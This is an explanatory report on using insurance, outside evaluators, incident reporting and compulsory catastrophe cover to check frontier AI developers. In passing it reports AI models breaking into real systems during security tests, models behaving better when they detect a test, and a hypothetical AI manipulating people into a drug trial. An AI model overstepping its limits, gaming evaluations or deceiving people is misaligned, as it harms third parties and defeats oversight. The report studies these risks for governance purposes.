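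An insurer can set conditions without knowing the chance of a biological attack. It could require a monthly check that the classifiers run on every route to a model. It could also require that an outside team attack the developer's monitoring and report how many harmful actions get through. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists a disclosure that agents had at one point run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, which also suggests a condition. Cyber insurers similarly required multi-factor authentication before anyone knew how large a discount it justified.

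These conditions would cover only problems that Anthropic had found and chosen to publish. An insurer that raised the premium after each disclosure would give developers a reason to publish less. The insurer would do better to charge more if the gap in coverage continues, and to leave the premium unchanged when a developer reports a gap and fixes it.

### Reviewers inside the developers

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, and that it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the METR team has company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's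 own risk teams.

Anthropic has given up its veto over what the METR team publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

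Outside access has already led Anthropic to discover one accident. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff found only while assembling records for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

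Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but an insurer might want someone to check a sample with another developer's model, in case Claude fails to recognise its own misconduct.

Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily make more evidence public. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had extensive private data, but it explains in the assessment that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

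In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes how one number differed between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

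In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. This difference is small, but it could decide how an insurance contract applies. Suppose a policy required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the speed of a developer's research. The developer would measure the speed using data the insurer couldn't see, and would save money by finding that it had not quite doubled. The insurer would need to name an outside assessor in the policy or choose a trigger that is easier to observe.

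Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the industry is talking about audits too early. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the piece independently, thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Cotra wants investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the investigators. An underwriter who sees only METR's verdict has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

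SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doesn't think METR should be trusted as a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

The last objection seems the strongest. METR can publish bad news, but it can't stop a release, and a developer could end the arrangement if it disliked the results. An insurer could discourage this by making METR's access a condition of cover, but only if the developer needed the cover.

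OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter to an insurer if the developer's policy came up for renewal in the meantime.

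A single review of several developers would help an underwriter more than separate reviews on different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this kind, assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If reviewers measured each developer in the same way, an insurer could charge careful developers less, which would reduce adverse selection.

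### Could an insurer see the private evidence?

None of these arrangements is known to entitle insurers to more than the public can read. An insurer would have to negotiate for access to the private version of a risk report and for permission to question the reviewers.

An insurer has a reasonable case for seeing the redacted material, because Anthropic redacted METR's assessment mainly to avoid helping competitors, and an insurer doesn't train models. But the same insurer might cover several developers, and would share the material with reinsurers and brokers, so a developer could fairly worry about leaks. One solution is for a single specialist to read the material at the developer's office and send the insurer answers to agreed questions, such as what share of harmful actions the monitoring missed. Legally privileged documents would be harder to obtain, because showing them to an insurer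 might let victims' lawyers demand them too.

METR's review warns that the private examples made the monitoring look worse. Under the duty of fair presentation, that may be enough to put a prudent insurer on notice to ask for them. A British insurer that read the review and asked nothing could therefore be in a weak position if it later argued that the developer had disclosed too little.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first audits may start before those standards are issued. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can usually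 decide who else sees the findings.

### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

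An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose and report, but an insurer can't assume that an independent auditor has checked those disclosures.

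An insurer can read the published frameworks, but it can't get the incident reports through public records requests because the California law, as enacted, exempts them. The state publishes only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. These could help an insurer estimate how often serious incidents happen across the industry, but not decide which developer to charge more.

The law also leaves out many incidents an insurer would want to know about. When a model escapes its developer's control, the incident counts if it causes death or injury. If the model breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, the incident may not count unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The state might therefore never have learned of Claude's four break-ins during security tests, although they are the kind of accident that leads to a claim.

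Schwarcz and Wolff support the law because they expect reports to build up the data that cyber insurers lacked. They think Congress could have required companies to report cyberattacks 20 years earlier than it did if it hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data. They also say the developer has to be the one that reports, because if a criminal uses a model to find a flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, but the developer may have a record of the requests.

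Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law caps the penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An insurer could impose a much larger loss by refusing to pay claims that follow from an incident the developer concealed. It could also require the developer to send it a copy of every report to a state and to report smaller incidents.

### Evaluation scores in place of claims

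Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing AI agents that treats test scores as "quasi-actuarial" data to make up for the missing loss history. This works only if the scores predict losses.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how much more an insurer would need to know. The institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

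That is a failure rate of 21 per cent, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 security tests a year, one in 1,000 has live internet access by mistake, and each incident costs $2 million:

> expected loss = 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.21 × $2 million = $4.2 million a year

If one test in 100 had internet access by mistake, the expected loss would be $42 million. The model and its score would be the same in both cases. The insurer would have to inspect the developer's test systems to know which figure to use, because testing the model can't measure how often staff accidentally connect it to the internet.

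Checking whether scores predict losses requires claims data, which the scores are supposed to replace. Suppose systems with good scores have a 2 per cent chance of a claim each year, and those with bad scores have a 4 per cent chance. An insurer would need about 2,300 customers, half in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. Insurers of deployers could have that many customers, but by the end of the year agents might be completing tasks eight times as long, and the scores might mean something different. No insurer could run the comparison on frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them.

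Tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research have saturated, as ai.rud.is notes, meaning the models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether developers have just trained their models to do well on alignment tests. Basing premiums on test scores would give developers another reason to do this. Insurers would have to keep some of their tests secret and replace them often.

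The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re raised a different problem in June 2026, which is that an insurer can't test a restricted model from outside. Nobody outside Anthropic can buy access to Model 2, for example. The models a developer keeps to itself may be its most capable, and they can cause accidents before any customer uses them, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

Trout and colleagues answer that waiting for claims would be worse, because claims data always lags behind AI, while an insurer can test a system before a customer uses it.

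This answer works well for deployers but less well for frontier developers. For a deployer, an imperfect score for the current system is probably more useful than accurate claims data for one that no longer exists, and the insurer can correct the price as claims come in. A frontier developer's worst losses would be too rare for the insurer to correct the price this way, and the insurer may not have access to the developer's riskiest models. It could require access to unreleased models as a condition of cover, since it would otherwise be pricing them from the developer's own scores.

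### A shared incident database

Accidents that cause little damage are much more common than catastrophes, and insurers could learn from them if somebody collected records of them in one place. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool their records of claims and incidents, as cyber insurers do through a body called CyberAcuView. They also recommend that the law require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and that the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary database of anonymous reports.

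CSIS also wants a two-track database at NIST. Both proposals take as their model the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA-run program that pilots and others use to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the other three depend on, because insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are before they can set any price.

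Insurers might be reluctant to share records that give them an advantage over competitors. Trout and colleagues argue that the advantage won't last, because AI changes so quickly that old claims soon lose their value. They point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims against American anaesthetists and used them to improve practice. Deaths fell sharply, and insurance became easier to get.

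Anaesthetists carry out similar procedures on millions of patients, so the same mistakes recur. Deployers of customer service agents may be similar enough for a database to reveal their common mistakes. For frontier developers, a database would help much more with ordinary accidents than with catastrophes. If it recorded 50 break-ins by AI models, none of which led to a disaster, an insurer still couldn't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that one in 17 such break-ins would.

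Anonymity would also be hard to preserve with so few developers. A report that described the model, the test and the failure in enough detail to be useful would often reveal which developer it came from. Removing those details would protect the developer but leave an underwriter unable to tell whether the same fault could occur at another company. For frontier developers, a compulsory report that names the company and goes to both its insurer and the state would probably be more useful than an anonymous one.

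## Proposals for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes

A frontier developer can turn away an insurer's inspectors because it can do business without a policy. Several scholars want the law to require developers to insure against catastrophes, which could cost more than any developer can pay and which insurers mostly decline to cover. A developer that needed a policy to operate would have to accept the insurer's inspections. But the insurer would inspect only as thoroughly as its own possible losses justified, and the policy limit caps those losses.

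### What a policy limit does to the incentive

Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the law makes it carry a policy that pays up to $20 billion. A safeguard would halve the chance. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $100 million:

> insurer's share of the benefit = policy limit ÷ total harm = $20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2 per cent

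The insurer still has a reason to prevent the accident, and it gains by insisting on the safeguard if the safeguard costs $50 million a year. If the cost were $500 million a year, the public would gain ten times that amount, but the insurer could not cut the premium by enough to pay for the safeguard.

Reducing the harm from an accident saves the insurer nothing if the harm still exceeds the $20 billion it would pay. Emergency controls that didn't prevent the accident but limited the harm to $300 billion would be worth $7 billion a year to the public, but the insurer would still pay $20 billion. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how much harm an accident would cause, so the insurer would put some value on controls that might keep it below $20 billion.

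Insurers would have no financial reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they hope that insurers would reduce the danger indirectly by covering smaller disasters with the same causes. A developer would get no discount on its premiums for a safeguard that helped only against extinction.

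How much a policy adds also depends on how much the developer already has to lose. A developer with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would save $655 million a year by halving the chance, so the insurer's $100 million raises the total by about 15 per cent. A developer with $5 billion would save only $25 million, so the same policy would multiply the total by five. For the richest developers, compulsory cover would mainly add an outsider's judgement.

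### Trout's narrow mandate

One of the two versions of such a law that Trout compares would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, from almost any insurer. Trout expects this to achieve little because insurers would underprice the policies to win customers and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would also buy their cover from captives, which are insurers they own.

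Trout prefers a law that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and cover only catastrophes, with policy limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude biological or nuclear harm, the failure of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents. Developers could not meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.

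Trout wants catastrophes insured separately from ordinary claims so that it is somebody's job to think about them. One insider said that insurers covering catastrophes within a broader policy might at best set up a working group, and at worst add the task to "someone's already crowded desk". An insurer with a few customers and billions at stake could not wait to learn the risk from claims, so it would have to study how an accident might happen.

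Insurers may not want to sell this cover. From conversations with them, Trout thinks a few might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Insurers probably would not offer limits much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they did not. Such an association is a pool that regulators can force insurers to join. It would charge more than a mutual and would probably spend less on preventing losses.

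The price would not stop the largest developers. At a rate of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. A price that high could also help the insurer get information, because much of it is a charge for uncertainty. A developer that opened its test systems to the insurer and got the rate down to 6 per cent would save $80 million a year, which is a good reason to let inspectors in whether or not they persuade it to change anything.

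The $2 billion limit is harder to defend. It is 0.2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, so halving the chance of the accident would save the insurer only $10 million a year. Trout argues that beyond some level of damage, a larger liability does not make anyone more careful. In an earlier paper, Trout suggests $200 billion as a point above which developers would do less but take no more care in what they did, and the $2 billion limit is a hundredth of that. A $200 billion policy would justify spending up to $1 billion a year on the same reduction in risk. Many useful precautions, such as postponing a major model by one day, cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

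Not training or releasing a model may also be the most important precaution, because a developer has no other way to avoid the risk if nobody knows how to make that model safe.

### Would a developers' mutual be an outside check?

In the mutual that Trout prefers, OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals would insure each other. The mutual might learn more than a commercial insurer could, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. The developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done. Members would share the cost of safety research that helps them all. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Kvist, also argues for peer review of accidents. Most lawsuits, by contrast, end in settlements that lawyers draft without any expert finding out what went wrong.

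A body owned by the developers is not an outsider in the ordinary sense. Trout answers that no single member would control its board, which is a good answer when one member is much more dangerous than the others. Suppose five developers share each $20 billion loss equally. A careless member with a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing such a loss costs the other four $800 million a year on average, while a careful member with a 1 per cent chance costs them $160 million. The other four would have a strong reason to make the careless member change, raise its premium or expel it.

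The answer is much weaker when all the members make the same mistake. Suppose each developer believes its chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. A research programme that would halve every member's chance would save the mutual $500 million a year, but the members would value it at $50 million and refuse to spend $200 million on it. Engineers on loan from the developers might share this belief. The members also share an interest in fast releases and rules that cost little to follow, and three of the five votes would be enough to protect that interest.

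Negligence law could make this worse, because courts often judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep claims down by keeping the usual standard low, and Trout warns that it might even oppose safety research that would raise the standard. A mutual of frontier developers would be in this position. Trout wants strict liability for catastrophes partly to avoid this problem.

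Members could also use the mutual against competitors. If cover were compulsory and only the mutual sold it, a developer expelled from the mutual would go out of business. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the rules on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would need clear, published standards to refuse cover safely.

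Developers in a mutual would probably check one another well, but the mutual would be a poor check on them as a group. Outside reinsurance would help if the reinsurer bore a large part of each loss and could inspect the members itself. Trout and colleagues expect outside insurers to take part but not to supply most of the money. A law could also reserve board seats for people with no ties to the industry.

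In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a harsher arrangement called shared residual liability. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would owe the rest. The proposal follows the American system in which a state's solvent insurers pay claims against an insurer that has failed.

Suppose five developers with $100 billion each share liability for catastrophes, and one of them has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The other four would have $400 billion at stake, so halving that chance would cut their expected losses by $2 billion a year, 20 times what it would save an insurer with a $20 billion limit. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how they might respond, for example by agreeing to develop and share alignment technology. They would need some right to inspect each other's companies, which an insurance contract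 can provide but shared liability does not. Developers might also doubt that any government would let one accident bankrupt the whole industry.

### Layers with the government on top

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power. According to CSIS, the report by Trout and colleagues sketches about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But Trout and colleagues give $500 million as the first layer of the nuclear scheme, and they call the proportions of their own AI version illustrative. They do expect private markets to manage catastrophes with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though under strain.

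If private insurance pays the first $500 million and the pool pays the next $20 billion, the government would pay the remaining $79.5 billion of a $100 billion accident. CSIS wants the industry to pay first so that developers and insurers keep a reason to prevent the loss.

The nuclear scheme also caps what the industry owes, and copying the cap could weaken AI developers' incentive to reduce risk. If the law capped liability at $20.5 billion, halving a 1 per cent chance of a larger catastrophe would be worth about $100 million a year to the whole industry. Without a cap, the same reduction would be worth $655 million to a single developer with Anthropic's cash. Trout would allow a cap but set it well above what the developer could be expected to pay.

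*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three tiers but uses the middle one differently. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover rare extreme events. The pool would therefore pay little or nothing towards the $100 billion accident. If private policies again paid $500 million, the government would bear almost all the rest, and developers would have little reason to worry about each other's disasters.

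Stetler's top tier draws on the federal terrorism insurance programme, among other precedents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped selling affordable terrorism cover. Construction projects stalled because banks required this cover for loans. In 2002 Congress promised federal help with the largest losses, which brought insurers back. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A similar subsidy would probably do more damage in AI because developers, who decide what to train and when to release it, have far more control over their risk than building owners have over terrorism.

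Someone also has to decide whether an event qualifies for cover, as the Treasury secretary does in the terrorism programme. CSIS wants an AI law to name this official in advance, define which failures of a foundation model qualify, and set a minimum loss. Otherwise, lawsuits over which events qualify could take up the scheme's first decade. "Failure" would be difficult to define. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, the government could argue that the model had worked as intended and the terrorists had caused the harm.

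CSIS argues that its proposed backstop would cost nothing if AI losses turn out to be insurable, because it would never pay out. That may be true for the federal budget, but a developer that expects a rescue can take less care long before any payout. However, the government would probably help victims of a huge disaster even if it had promised nothing, and a formal promise at least lets it ask for something in return, such as security measures or a fee.

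### Charging developers before the catastrophe

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters and charge them a fee for each large training run according to its risk. If the fee equals the expected harm, a developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage pays $10 billion. Halving that chance saves the developer $5 billion, which is also the reduction in expected harm to the public. The government does not need $1 trillion in a fund for this to work. The fee can reflect harms above any policy limit, in principle including extinction, because the developer pays before any disaster happens.

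The difficulty is setting it. The nuclear scheme's federal fees once depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so they gave owners no reason to run their plants more safely. Trout would instead survey experts, including the developers, and pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more when it is more common than people predicted:

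> score for an answer = log (share of experts who gave it ÷ share the experts predicted)

Suppose 30 per cent of the experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 100, when the group had predicted that 15 per cent would. Those experts get a bonus because their answer is twice as common as expected. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly do best under this method by saying what they believe. Developers would still want a low fee, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

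The method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, which may still be wrong. If they sincerely settle on 0.1 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent, the fee falls to $1 billion and the developer's reward for halving the risk falls to $500 million. That is still five times what the insurer with a $20 billion limit would save from the same reduction. Trout says the method needs more testing.

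In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe after a near miss. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough willing participants and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The court would order the company responsible to compensate them for their injuries and to pay punitive damages for the risk that a system that would deceive people this way could have caused a catastrophe.

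The largest catastrophe that such damages can account for depends on how many near misses come before it:

> largest harm priced in full = near misses per catastrophe × the most a developer and its insurer can pay

If developers can pay $20 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, then 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe would be enough for the damages to reflect $20 trillion of harm. Ten near misses would be enough for only $200 billion, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would need 50. An insurer that covered these damages would have to worry about the catastrophe years before it happened, but some American states do not let insurers pay punitive damages.

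Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional, that courts would produce erratic estimates, and that developers might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards. The objection about estimates is serious. After 50 harmless break-ins by AI models, the chance that a given break-in leads to a $1 trillion catastrophe could still be anything up to 1 in 17, so a jury could defend any figure from almost nothing to $59 billion for a single break-in.

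Weil concedes that the approach fails if near misses are rare. They may be rarest with the kind of model that worries many researchers most, one that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape human control. Weil suggests that if near misses are rare, the government might have to approve models before release, as it does with drugs.

### Catastrophe bonds and a safety index

Financial markets have far more money than insurers do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers draw on this money, as hurricane insurers do. Investors would put money into a fund of safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Because the fund would already hold the most it could have to pay, it could not go bankrupt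 as an insurer can.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of the fund in an average year and would want four to six times that as compensation for the uncertainty:

> yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers paid $10 million each, the fund could hold about $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, and that regulators could make the bonds compulsory.

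An independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" would score each developer's safeguards, and the score would determine part of what the developer pays. At a multiple of five, a developer that cut its expected loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would pay 6 per cent of the fund each year instead of 12. On a $100 million bond, it would save $6 million a year, six times the fall in expected losses, because investors charge so much for uncertainty. But $6 million is only about 47 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

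The investors would rely on the index instead of inspecting anything themselves, and whoever compiled it would not lose money if a score were wrong. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody still has to do the expensive work of assessing the developer, and that such bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. AI bonds might be harder to sell, because a catastrophe would probably also lower the price of AI shares that the same investors own. According to the article, a lack of buyers would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors could not tell how high the risk was.

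The bonds could pay after a court judgment, which might take years, or after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to resources above a set amount. Using a measurable event would be faster, but the bonds could then pay when there was little damage, or fail to pay when there was a great deal. The bonds could also pay once AI losses across the whole industry passed a threshold. That would avoid arguments over whose model was to blame, but it would make a developer's payout depend partly on how careful its rivals were.

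| Proposal | Who pays for a catastrophe | Who has reason to inspect the developer | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | A mutual of developers or a pool of insurers, up to the limit | The mutual or pool | The developer's liability for a catastrophe of a kind the law names |
| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its rivals | Its rivals | A catastrophe that the developer cannot pay for |
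| CSIS's layers | Private insurance, an industry pool, then the government | Insurers and other developers | An event that meets a legal definition |
| Stetler's tiers | Private insurance, then mainly the government | Insurers, up to the point where federal money begins | Liability, then an extreme event |
| Terrorism-style backstop | Insurers, then the government | Insurers, for the share they keep | An official's decision |
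| Trout's government fee | The government, after developers have paid fees | Nobody directly; experts estimate the risk | A training run for the fee, a disaster for the payout |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Whoever compiles the index | A judgment, a measured event or industry-wide losses |
| Weil's punitive damages | The developer, in advance, through near misses | The developer, and its insurer if the law allows cover | A verdict after a smaller harm |

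### Objections to compulsory cover

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the federal government should require insurers to price hypothetical scenarios for the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with terrorist attacks. This precedent is his answer to the many people who doubt that anyone can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout's review of past cases offers some support. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they had thought about, such as nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths, but badly with those they had not considered, such as the 2001 attacks and the long business closures of 2020. Describing AI catastrophes in advance should therefore help.

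A scenario helps an insurer estimate how much an event would cost, but is much less useful for estimating how often to expect one. An insurer could still set conditions for coverage, as cyber insurers did. A government agency deciding whether to allow a model would face the same uncertainty.

Insurers might also lobby to protect developers from lawsuits, because they would be paying the claims. Trout cites a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found little evidence that insurers had great influence, and notes that courts tend to award more against defendants with insurance. This evidence comes from an industry of many separate insurers, whereas a mutual would belong to the AI developers and would presumably lobby for whatever they wanted.

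Public backstops raise questions of fairness as well as incentives. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) asks why public money should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Tran focuses mainly on harm that crosses borders, which the American proposals leave largely unresolved. For example, it is unclear whether a federal fund would pay if a model trained in California disabled hospitals in Kenya.

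Compulsory insurance might also give governments an excuse not to build their own expertise. Trout acknowledges this risk but argues that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers, for example, lobbied for the law that made airbags compulsory. Governments can also run classified tests, which insurers cannot, of whether models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from them. Private self-regulation has also worked best when companies feared that the government would otherwise step in, which requires a government able to do so.

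An insurance policy is poor evidence that a model is safe, though people may treat it as proof. An insurer can cover a dangerous model if the premium is high enough. A yearly premium of 10 per cent of the policy's limit would, on average, cover claims even if the chance of a total loss were 9 per cent a year. Lawmakers are already giving legal weight to private approval of AI systems. CSIS reports that a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 will let companies use verification by a licensed private body as evidence in civil suits, and that a California bill would protect certified systems from some liability. A law that made insurance compulsory could state that having a policy is no defence.

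### Bills in Congress and the states

Trout's mandate still seems to be only a proposal. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They do not create the captive market that Trout has in mind.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a company normally owes damages only if it was careless, so this would not provide the strict liability that Trout wants alongside a mutual.

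The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflict over who pays. In the same month, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would make insurance more valuable to developers, but would not by themselves force developers to buy it or to pay for a catastrophe that cost more than they owned.
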